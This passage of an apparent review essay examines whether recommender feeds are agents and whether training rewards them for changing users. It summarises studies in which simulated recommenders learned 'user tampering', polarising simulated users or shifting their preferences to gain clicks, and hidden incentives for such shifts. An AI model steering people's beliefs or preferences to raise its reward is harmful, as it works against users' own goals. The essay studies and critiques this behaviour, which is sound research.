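The agents and goals we identify in a system also depend on how finely we examine it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, takes the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues show that, examined separately, the critic aims at accurate predictions and the actor only at following the critic's ratings, but together they form a single agent that aims at the reward. Similarly, the model inside a ranking service may only predict user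 responses while the service as a whole pursues engagement.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This is a fair objection to anyone who says that feeds are or are not agents without specifying a frame, but it is less damaging once the frame is fixed. If two people agree to test the frozen ranking service, with clicks as the goal, they will get the same result from the banner experiment. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose the frame.

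### Thermostats and agency by degrees

*Intelligent agents*, Roli's slides based on Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Dennett was also willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. If thermostats count as agents, calling a recommender an agent seems to tell us very little about it. Russell, quoted by Scientific American, says that AI researchers have treated all systems as agents for decades and that "some of them are very simple".

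Agency can also be treated as something that comes in degrees and kinds. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) lists seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, deciding, planning, learning from errors, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has several to a modest degree. On this approach, the bandit differs from the most-popular list because it forms expectations and corrects them, and a reinforcement learner may also plan. A thermostat can still count as an agent, though it has little in common with the bandit or the reinforcement learner.

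Dung uses five dimensions for the same purpose and stresses that one system can have more agency than another in some respects and less in others. This approach has no agreed list of dimensions and no agreed point at which a system becomes an agent. A system's profile on these dimensions therefore can't settle by itself whether the system is an agent, which someone may need to know to decide, for instance, who should answer for a harm.

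In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook draws up an agential profile of a recommender. His example is a deep neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose videos on a platform like YouTube, with watch time as the reward. He rates it on eight dimensions, which he condensed from work in philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI.

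| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's rating | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about particular results in varied situations | High | Training fits all its actions to one objective |
| Structural coherence | Parts that work together | High | Engineers often train the whole network at once for one objective |
| Learning | Behaviour that depends on experience | Fairly high | It models complex preferences, but needs more data than animals do and can't transfer what it learns to other tasks |
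| Flexibility | Behaviour that depends on context | Moderate to high | It tailors choices from a huge, changing catalogue, but can't invent new kinds of action |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without an outside prompt | Low to moderate | It selects without supervision, but only when a user prompts it |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate | It can plan a sequence, but has no lasting memory or identity |
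| Reflexivity | Reflecting on goals and reasons | Very low | It has no machinery for this |
| Embodiment | Having a physical body in an environment | Very low | It has no body to move or maintain |

Crook offers the ratings as rough estimates, and they describe an unusually capable recommender. The fixed filter would score much lower on learning, and the many deployed systems that rank by immediate responses would score lower on temporal coherence.

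### How a learning agent can influence a user

Crook is interested in agency because he wants to explain how a system like this can harm its users. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) gave an earlier account of how it could do so in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. They define an intelligent software agent as a program that uses a model of its environment to achieve its goals and keeps updating that model from what it observes. In the cases they study, the program's reward depends on what a user does. The bandit and the reinforcement learner fit this definition well, but the fixed filter doesn't, because it never updates its model.

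Burr and colleagues describe both the software and the user as trying to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × its value)

"An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users" (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) classifies influence by the part of the user's decision it affects. Coercion restricts the available actions, as when a viewer can't skip an advertisement. Deception, such as clickbait, gives the user a false idea of what an option is worth. Influence without either of these is persuasion, which the paper divides into trading and nudging. In trading, the software offers something that benefits both sides, such as an article the reader values and the site earns money from. Nudging exploits the shortcuts people use instead of working out the best choice, for example by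 showing that a user's friends have all shared a story.

These are first-order effects, which leave the user's beliefs and values unchanged. Burr and colleagues also describe second-order effects, in which long use changes what the user believes (the probabilities in the user's sum) or finds rewarding (the values). They give political polarisation and behavioural addiction as possible examples, but found too little evidence in 2018 to settle whether recommenders cause addiction.

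A system doesn't have to be an agent to influence people in these ways. A company can put an unskippable advertisement in front of a most-popular list, and every list nudges people through the order of its items. Learning matters because the software can find an effective method that nobody programmed. A bandit may learn that misleading headlines attract clicks, but clicks don't show whether readers were glad they clicked.

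Burr and colleagues illustrate this problem with an experiment that Cristianini and others ran in 2012. The researchers used headlines and short descriptions to train a model on which "Top Stories" attracted clicks from readers of six news outlets, including the BBC. They then used it to rank 33 outlets by their appeal to the BBC's audience. The *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* all ranked above the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that software trained on clicks may learn what people can't resist instead of what they want. But the ranking is a prediction from a model that had learned to tell popular BBC stories from unpopular ones, and BBC readers shown the tabloid stories might not have clicked on them.

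There is more direct evidence that matching a message to a person can work. Matz and colleagues ran online studies of 3.5 million people, in which advertisements tailored to personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These studies measured how well the technique works and don't show that recommenders discover it by themselves.

### Crook's argument about harm

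People recognise agents automatically, mostly by bodies, self-propelled movement, visible goals and persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling stray dog sees at once that it has aims of its own and changes route. Crook calls this "negotiating" the dog's agency, meaning dealing with it while still achieving one's own goals. A video recommender shows few of the signs that would make a person cautious, but it learns, adapts and pursues its objective effectively. Crook argues that the danger comes from this unusual combination, which makes the recommender hard to negotiate with.

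This matters when the system is adversarial. Crook defines system A as adversarial towards system B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against B's own higher-order goals. Higher-order goals are those that people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as health or a career. An action goes against such a goal if it makes success less likely than some reasonable alternative would have. A student who wants to pass an exam acts against that goal by watching videos until three in the morning, because going to bed would have given them a better chance of passing. The system can be adversarial without representing the student's goals and without anyone having intended the conflict.

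Crook sets four conditions for saying that a system's agential profile helps to explain a harm:

1. The person suffers harm from acting against their higher-order goals while interacting with the system.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising a measure that depends on the person acting in that way.
3. Without the system's agent-like properties, the harm would not have occurred or would have been less severe.
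4. If the person had recognised the system as an agent, the harm would not have occurred or would have been less severe.

He then applies them to digital addiction, meaning habitual overuse of digital technology. For the first condition, he cites research in which many users report spending more time on platforms than they would like, and studies that link excessive use to poorer mental health. The users' reports are better evidence, because the correlation with poorer mental health could also arise if unhappy people use platforms more.

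On the second condition, Crook points out that platforms funded by advertising depend on attention. Their exact objectives are often secret, but he thinks their recommenders clearly behave as if maximising something close to time spent. But watch time also rises when the student spends an hour on a useful lecture, so a recommender that maximises it is adversarial towards some people at some times and helps them at others.

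For the third condition, he cites Hasan and colleagues, who reported that recommender systems increased excessive use of video sites, and Cao and colleagues, who reported a similar finding on personalisation in social media. He thinks the most plausible explanation is that these systems are goal-directed and flexible and use learned strategies. The condition concerns what would happen without these agent-like properties, so a more direct test would compare excessive use of the same site when it has a learning recommender and when it has only a most-popular list.

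Crook calls the fourth condition the "most contentious". Recognising a system as an agent is hard to define exactly and hard to measure. His evidence comes from experiments in which people responded differently to systems depending on how researchers described them, and he regards it as only suggestive. Another reason to doubt the condition is that people who know an app takes more of their time than they want to give it don't necessarily stop using it. Burr and colleagues cite data in which 64% of users regretted their use of Facebook, though they spent an average of 59 minutes a day on it.

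Crook could answer that he means an automatic reaction, like the runner's to the dog, and that someone can know what a feed is for without reacting to it that way. He proposes that researchers vary the cues that trigger this reaction and see whether users become more careful. If they do, he suggests, the law could require companies to tell users that they are dealing with a partly agential system. If users recognise the agent and watch as much as before, the fourth condition fails, and what the recommender can do would have to explain the harm, whether or not people see it as an agent.

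## Whether a recommender can learn to change its users

Stuart Russell argues that a recommender rewarded for clicks will learn to change people so that they click more, which is a stronger claim than that recommenders count as agents. A forum post, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, reproduces the argument from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell writes that the way to get more clicks is to change people's preferences "so that they become more predictable", rather than to show them what they already like, because it is easier to pick items that a predictable person will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

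Russell repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, which the New Statesman (2021) reviewed. He was more guarded in the World Economic Forum interview *What is AI?* (2022), saying that algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He also said that outsiders don't know what social media does to society because the companies keep the data to themselves.

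As a claim about today's feeds, the argument needs four premises:

1. What a recommender shows people can change what they later want.
2. The training rewards the recommender for such changes.
3. The learning method can discover how to bring them about.
4. Companies train the recommenders they deploy in this way.

Few people would dispute that what people read can change their preferences. Russell points out that reading the *Financial Times* does so. The forum post's writer accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain from it might be too small to distinguish from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from matching their present tastes. The writer also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them about something new. Someone who discovers a YouTube channel may click on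 its later videos without having changed in any deeper way.

### Counting tomorrow's clicks

The second premise depends on how far ahead the training counts rewards. Suppose a recommender can show a user item A or item B today. Item A earns 0.5 clicks on average today and doesn't change the user, who clicks 0.5 times tomorrow. Item B earns only 0.4 clicks today but changes the user, who then clicks 0.8 times tomorrow.

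A one-step learner maximises the next response, so it picks A. A two-step learner maximises a sum:

value = clicks today + γ × clicks tomorrow

The discount factor, γ, sets how much tomorrow counts compared with today. B has the higher value when 0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is above one third.

| | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Value if γ = 0 | Value if γ = 0.2 | Value if γ = 0.9 |
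|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Item B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

The sum doesn't reflect why the user clicks more tomorrow. The two-step learner would assign item B the same value whether it was the first episode of a good serial, an introduction to birdwatching or a video that left the viewer angry and looking for more of the same.

A one-step learner, which maximizes only today's clicks, can also change its users. If item B earned 0.6 clicks today, a one-step learner would show it, and the user would change just as much as with a learner that also counts future clicks. But the one-step learner would show B because of today's clicks, and would still show it if B had no effect on tomorrow's.

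### Learners that look further ahead than intended

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that making a recommender look only one step ahead can fail to remove its incentive to change users. The paper calls an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and "hidden" if it would not. A one-step recommender may have an incentive to change its users that its training hides.

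In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. But the researchers set the learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so the learners should defect.

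Learners trained with a basic method did defect. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still looked only one step ahead, but those that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. Large populations often came to cooperate. Learners trained with Q-learning, another common method, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any outer loop. A learner's previous move was usually the same as its current one, so Q-learning credited the current move with rewards that the previous one had earned.

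Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed. Showing simulated users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article used the service more. Recommenders trained with the outer loop became accurate sooner than ordinary ones, and their users' interests shifted faster and further. When the two kinds were equally accurate, those trained with the outer loop caused more change only if they predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The researchers stress that they wrote the shifts into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can amplify such changes, not that real readers change in this way.

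Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier actions, largely prevented the problem in the simple tests but not in the toy feed.

Companies run something like an outer loop when they test two versions of a feed for several weeks and keep the one people use more. Each version serves its own group of users, so any lasting change it makes in them affects that version's results. With only two versions to choose from, the selection is probably much weaker than in the experiments, where larger populations of learners made the problem worse.

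### Simulated users who can be polarised

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies learners that are supposed to look ahead. In its opening example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs, so Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Later clicks depend on interests that the recommender can't observe, and its recommendations may change those interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender can learn "user tampering" if changing those interests would raise its expected reward.

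To test whether a recommender would learn to change its users, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed with a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each of five users received 30 recommendations. The "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

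Under the rule, a recommender can get more clicks overall by giving up some early. If the strong-left user's chances never changed, 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. But if ten right-wing posts raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to 0.75, those ten would get one click and the next 20, all left-wing, would get 15, for a total of 16.

The Q-learning recommender learned such a strategy. It began by showing left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their leanings. Then it showed them mainly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks, and in the second half it switched to left-wing posts. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom the recommender could not polarise, mostly got centrist posts.

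A much cruder recommender received similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept using whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a milder one did about as well. But the result also suggests that deliberate polarisation brought little extra reward, even in a world designed to reward it. The comparison is imperfect because the crude recommender's random posts also polarised users a little.

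Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best strategy for a problem this small. Industrial systems, which use neural networks and choose among millions of items, have no such guarantee. The simulation is therefore good evidence that training can reward tampering, but weaker evidence that a deployed system would learn to do it.

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues compared one-step and long-term learners in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In their simulation, users' preferences could drift towards two regions where users chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. The long-term learner drove users strongly towards one spot, and the one-step learner did so less strongly.

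The researchers scored each recommender's items by the preferences users had at the time, by their original preferences, and by those they would have developed with random recommendations. They used the random recommendations to approximate how people change "naturally".

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by original preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
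| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term learner scored highest on engagement, the usual measure, but its users ended up with items they would not have valued earlier. When the researchers added the other two scores to the training objective, engagement fell somewhat, but users' preferences ended up much closer to where they started. The results were similar when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past choices, the only kind of user model a real company would have.

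Carroll and colleagues tested only recommender systems that they had trained on simulated users, in a setting they chose so that a long-term learner would act on its incentive to influence users. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nonetheless reported that the work revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate" people's preferences, beliefs and moods.

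### Reinforcement learning in deployed feeds

YouTube has published one of the most detailed accounts of reinforcement learning in a working feed. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that adds up rewards for activities such as clicking and watching over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation. The more reward follows a video, the more the training method, REINFORCE, raises the chance that the system will recommend it again in similar circumstances.

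This learner counted later behaviour, as Russell's argument requires, but only within hours of a recommendation. It could learn that one video tends to start a long evening of watching, but a recommendation that slowly changed someone's politics would get no credit for clicks it brought months later. The learner was also only one of many sources of candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the candidates before anyone saw them.

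The recommender learned from records of what earlier recommenders had shown, which is another obstacle to learning how to change people. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues gave ten items values from 1 to 10 and had the old recommender show the worst items most often. Without a correction, the new recommender would favour items 5 and 6, which had moderate values and had been shown fairly often. The correction gives more weight to items that the new recommender would choose more often than the old one did. With this correction, the new recommender found item 10, the best one.

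That simulation assumed that recommendations don't change users. In the real system, the correction ignores how often the new recommender would bring users into each "state", the system's summary of a person's interests and history. Chen and colleagues made this approximation because the full correction gave unstable estimates. A learner trained this way can still credit a video with what followed it, but it may badly misjudge a long sequence of recommendations unlike any in the records.

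YouTube's live experiments don't settle whether a recommender that plans further ahead changes its users. Both groups in each experiment had the same reward function, so none of the experiments compared a short horizon with a long one. The largest reported gain in watch time, 0.85%, came from adjusting the correction for a page that shows several videos at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that each improved version became the baseline for the next, so the gains can't simply be added together.

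Minmin Chen, one of the system's designers, said at a conference in 2019, "We can really lead the users towards a different state," which she contrasted with recommending familiar content. The *New Statesman*, which took the quotation from the *New York Times*, explained that the aim was to expand users' tastes so that they would spend more time on the site. Her remark is evidence that the designers hoped to change what people watched, but it doesn't show that the system made anyone more extreme or more predictable.

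More recent work suggests that long-term learning is spreading but is not yet the norm. In the Pinterest paper *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Feng and colleagues (2025) write that reinforcement learning "remains scarce" in very large recommenders. They train their own system on simulated users, whose responses come from an existing one-step model. In a live test on a video platform, it increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% compared with a one-step recommender.

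RecoMind looks ahead only to the end of a session and can exploit only the changes in behaviour that the existing model predicts. If that model has not learned that a certain run of videos makes people angrier and keeps them watching, RecoMind won't learn this by practising on it.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has tried to produce longer-term effects. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a learner that assigns value to the continuing relationship between a viewer and a creator. In late 2024 the company used it for a fifth of the users of its short-video feed. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. These results partly address the worry about noise, since a company with enough users can detect very small long-term gains, but it is harder to work out which of thousands of recommendations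 produced them.

Companies can also pursue long-term goals without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports on a Pinterest system that predicts whether people will return to items they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by roughly 1%. A ranker that includes tomorrow's predicted clicks in today's score would pick item B in the earlier example, even though it makes only one decision at a time. Assessing a feed therefore requires knowing how far ahead its objective reaches, regardless of its training method.

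*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the kind of correction YouTube used so that it covers several recommendations in a row. The system still trains entirely on past records, without access to the live service.

These systems make the fourth premise partly true, since some companies do reward recommenders for what people do later. But people may watch longer and return more often because the recommendations got better or because the people themselves changed, so the live results don't show whether any of these systems has learned the strategy Russell describes.

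### Change, cause and selection

If a platform's users have more extreme political views in December than in January, and their feeds have become more extreme too, this doesn't show that the recommender changed the users. An election or an argument at work may have changed them, and the recommender may have adjusted to their new tastes.

To show that a feed changed its users, researchers need to randomly assign people to different feeds, as they have done in studies of political opinions on X. Even a clear effect wouldn't show that training had favoured changing users. A one-step ranker may promote angry posts because people click on them today, and this may make its users angrier even though nobody optimised for that. Such a system could still be adversarial in Crook's sense.

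Russell's claim requires evidence that training favoured certain recommendations because of how they changed people. Under a test proposed by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Kenton and colleagues use a similar check, in which they cut the link between an agent's choice and its result.

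Researchers can simulate a world in which videos don't affect viewers, but a company can't create one with real users. It could get part of the way by training two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they count rewards, and assigning users to them at random. After some months, it would show both groups the same items and ask them the same questions about their views. If the long-term recommender had given up early clicks to show certain items, and those items had changed what people wanted, it would be more plausible that training had selected for changing users. The company would still have to rule out the forum writer's explanation, that viewers had merely found a new channel they liked.

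## The feed as an emergent social process

A feed can change people even if nobody trained the recommender to change them. Users, creators and regularly retrained models respond to one another, and their responses can add up to an emergent pattern that nobody aims at or controls. In *T-RECS*, a paper about software for simulating recommenders, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) give the example of a traffic jam. The jam can move backwards along the road although every driver is trying to go forwards, and nobody could find the cause by inspecting the cars one at a time.

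Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. A weakly emergent pattern follows from the parts and the rules they obey, but in practice one can predict it only by simulating the interactions step by step. A strongly emergent property would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and their interactions. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent.

Nothing about feeds requires strong emergence. The dispute is over whether someone could explain a feed by studying the model alone, or the users one by one, and weak emergence is enough to rule that out. Simulations can show only weak emergence, because the computer derives every result from rules that the researchers wrote.

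A weakly emergent pattern can still be intended. An operator could run simulations until it found a setting that produced quarrels, then choose that setting, and the quarrels would still be weakly emergent. Anyone who calls a feed emergent in the full sense must therefore also show that nobody aimed at the pattern or controlled it.

The argument for calling feeds emergent social processes starts from patterns that don't belong to any single part. A song's popularity depends on how many people have already played it and who hears about it next. Polarisation depends on who follows and answers whom. Posting norms, such as ending every post with a question, spread when creators copy what got replies for others. The trained model estimates one person's response to one item, and each user decides only on their own clicks, follows and posts, so neither determines a song's popularity or a platform's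 tone. Both influence these outcomes, but their effects depend on what everyone else does.

### The same songs with different hits

A song is normally released only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would become a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) made such a check possible with an experiment known as Music Lab, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them hear, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

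Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random among eight "worlds", and each person saw only the downloads from their own world. Every song began with zero downloads in every world, so the worlds differed only in who was assigned to them and what those people chose.

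The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who chose independently. They measured its unpredictability by averaging the differences in its share between every pair of worlds. For example, if a song took 2% of downloads in one world, 4% in another and 9% in a third, the differences would be 2, 7 and 5 percentage points, or about 4.7 on average.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and a song's success varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else could happen. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not remove this unpredictability. That fits weak emergence, since a forecaster would also need to know the order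 in which people would arrive and how each would respond to the download counts.

The researchers ran the experiment twice with different layouts. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, people who saw the download counts also saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. This most-popular list made success more unequal and harder to predict. The researchers influenced how big the hits would be by choosing the layout, but they didn't choose which songs became hits.

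Music Lab had no personalisation, and participants took part only once and couldn't discuss the songs. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it. The experiment is strong evidence that interaction can produce a result that neither the items nor the people determine in advance, because it assigned real people to its worlds at random.

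### Predictions that change what they predict

In Music Lab, people responded to a record of past choices, but on most platforms they respond to predictions, which engineers then revise based on those responses. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict.

Suppose a service predicts how interested a user is in birdwatching, measured as the chance that the user will click on a video about it. Without any recommendations the chance is 0.3. The higher the prediction, the more such videos the service shows, and the more the user comes to like them:

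true interest = 0.3 + 0.5 × predicted interest

Engineers train the first model on records from before the service recommended anything, so it predicts 0.30. Once the service acts on that prediction, interest rises to 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. The engineers notice that the prediction is too low and retrain the model on the new records.

| Model | Predicted interest | True interest once the model is in use | Error |
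|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.075 |
| Third | 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.0375 |
| After many rounds | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Each retraining halves the error, which would look like steady improvement to the engineers. The process settles at 0.6, where the prediction produces exactly the interest it predicts. By then interest has doubled, although nobody aimed for that and each model was only fitted to the latest data.

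Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to such a model if, among other conditions, the predictions don't affect the data too strongly. In the example, interest rises by half of any increase in the prediction. If it rose by the full amount, each round would raise the chance of a click by another 0.3 until it reached 1.

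The birdwatching service also exploits user tampering by Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, because its prediction would have stayed at 0.30 if recommendations had no effect on preferences. A recommender can therefore test positive even if training didn't reward it for changing users' preferences.

The formula is an assumption, and real interests may respond much less or fade with repetition. It illustrates how a drift could happen, but measurements are needed to know how often it does.

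### A platform of simulated users

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small social network populated with language models. Each of its 500 users had a persona drawn from a survey of American voters, with an age, income, religion, party and interests. A language model expanded each persona into a biography. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. GPT-4o-mini made these decisions based on the user's biography and timeline.

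Three familiar problems appeared:

- **Partisan echo chambers.** Users mostly followed their own side. The average score was −0.84 on an index where −1 means that all links stay within a group and 0 means an even split, so about 92% of links stayed within a group.
- **Concentrated attention.** The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts got 90% of the reposts.
- **An advantage for more partisan users.** They had slightly more followers and reposts. The correlations were only 0.11 and 0.09, and in one of the five runs they almost vanished.

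Larooij and Törnberg trace all three to reposting. A repost shows a post to people who don't follow its author, and some of them become followers and see the author's later posts. If people repost what provokes them, provocative authors gain more followers, whose own reposts then affect what spreads next.

They then tried six remedies, in versions more extreme than a company would likely adopt. The first four affected only the half of each timeline that came from accounts the user didn't follow.

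| Change | Following one's own side | Concentration of attention | Advantage of more partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show newest posts first | No reduction | Fell sharply | Grew |
| Favour posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Fell somewhat | No measurable change |
| Favour posts from political opponents | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning | Fell slightly | Rose slightly | Fell substantially |
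| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | Little change | Rose slightly | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg's set-up doesn't quite support their conclusion that the problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. In the original version, five of the ten posts in every timeline came from strangers, and the platform used a simple popularity ranking that favoured those with many reposts. When the researchers showed the newest posts instead, the most-followed user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, so much of the concentration of followers came from the ranking rule. Their conclusion holds up better for partisan following, which persisted under all six changes.

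The simulation also measured who followed whom and whose posts spread, which is different from whether anyone's politics changed.

### How the network alters a recommender's effect

An older type of simulation uses rules instead of language models, which makes its results easier to explain. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) gives each of 500 users an opinion between −1 and 1. Users pay attention only to posts within 0.45 of their own opinion, and move part of the way towards the average of those posts. For example, if a user at 0 sees posts at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the user ignores the last one. If the strength of influence is one half, the user then moves halfway towards 0.3, the average of the other two, and ends up at 0.15. Users also sometimes unfollow someone they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with instead.

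The researchers compared random recommendations with two alternatives: posts by people who shared many connections with the user, and posts with opinions closest to the user's. They tracked segregation, where people follow those who think like them, separately from polarisation, where opinions across the whole population split into camps.

Either opinions or the network could split first, even with random recommendations. Opinions split first when users changed their minds quickly, but when they changed their minds slowly, they had time to rearrange whom they followed, and the network segregated first. Recommending similar opinions pushed the network towards segregating first if users changed their opinions and their connections at comparable rates.

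Many of the networks that segregated first stayed split when reposting was allowed, whereas nearly all of them reached a single shared opinion without it. Zhao and colleagues explain that reposts carry opinions beyond an author's followers, but the resulting fluctuations can trap small groups in separate positions before the whole population converges. Nobody could predict this effect from the reposting rule alone, since reposting seems to connect people.

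In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022) simulated services that suggest whom to follow. These strengthened echo chambers only if like-minded people were already more likely to be connected. If the network had already split into separate communities, the effect was negligible or reversed. The results were similar whether the simulated people formed opinions by a rule like Zhao and colleagues' or by testing a new option, such as a drug, and sharing their results. The same code can therefore have a large effect on one network and hardly any on another, as we would expect if the feed is an emergent social process.

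Some of the grouping in these models comes from their assumptions. In Zhao and colleagues' model, users can't learn from anyone who strongly disagrees with them, and they don't move away from opinions they dislike. Opinions might develop differently in a model where users could do either.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulated users built from language models can respond to the content of a post, so researchers don't have to write a rule for every reaction. But a language model has learned from a great deal of writing about partisan politics and echo chambers. When a simulated Democrat follows other Democrats, the cause may be events on the simulated platform or what the model had already learned about Democrats.

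Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, argue that it is usually very hard to tell emergence from the effects of training data, prompts or the rules of the simulation. They rebuilt another team's echo-chamber simulation and changed one part at a time. With GPT-4o-mini, a measure of how closely users' opinions matched those of their neighbours ended at 0.41. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, it ended at −0.11, because opinions still moved but neighbours no longer came to resemble each other.

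In another test, the researchers compared how active simulated users were with a recommender and with a chronological feed. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, activity did not differ meaningfully, because everyone was close to the limit. With a limit of 20, users took 16.9 actions with one recommender and 15.6 with the chronological feed. Both numbers are implausibly high for someone who has seen only ten posts. When the researchers prompted users to behave more realistically, activity fell to about two actions per turn, and the difference shrank or disappeared. A team that had tried only one of these settings could have reported its result as a finding about feeds.

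Simulated users also have difficulty reproducing toxic behaviour and produce limited variety, according to *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), so a simulation may leave out some of what makes a real platform quarrelsome. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes a check for echo-chamber studies that keeps 100 users' opinions fixed and varies settings such as the size of the feed, the length of users' memory and how often they act.

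Larooij and Törnberg partly answer the worry about relying on a single model, since they found the same broad patterns on their original platform with Llama and DeepSeek models. But these models and the first one may all have learned the same stereotypes from similar text. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point, which seems right. The simulations are useful for finding ways a rule might go wrong, but experiments on live feeds are much better evidence of what people do.

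### Processes that continue when participants change

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gives a general account of undirected processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the walker catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also "agent-agnostic", meaning it doesn't much matter who fills which role. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that friend's alone.

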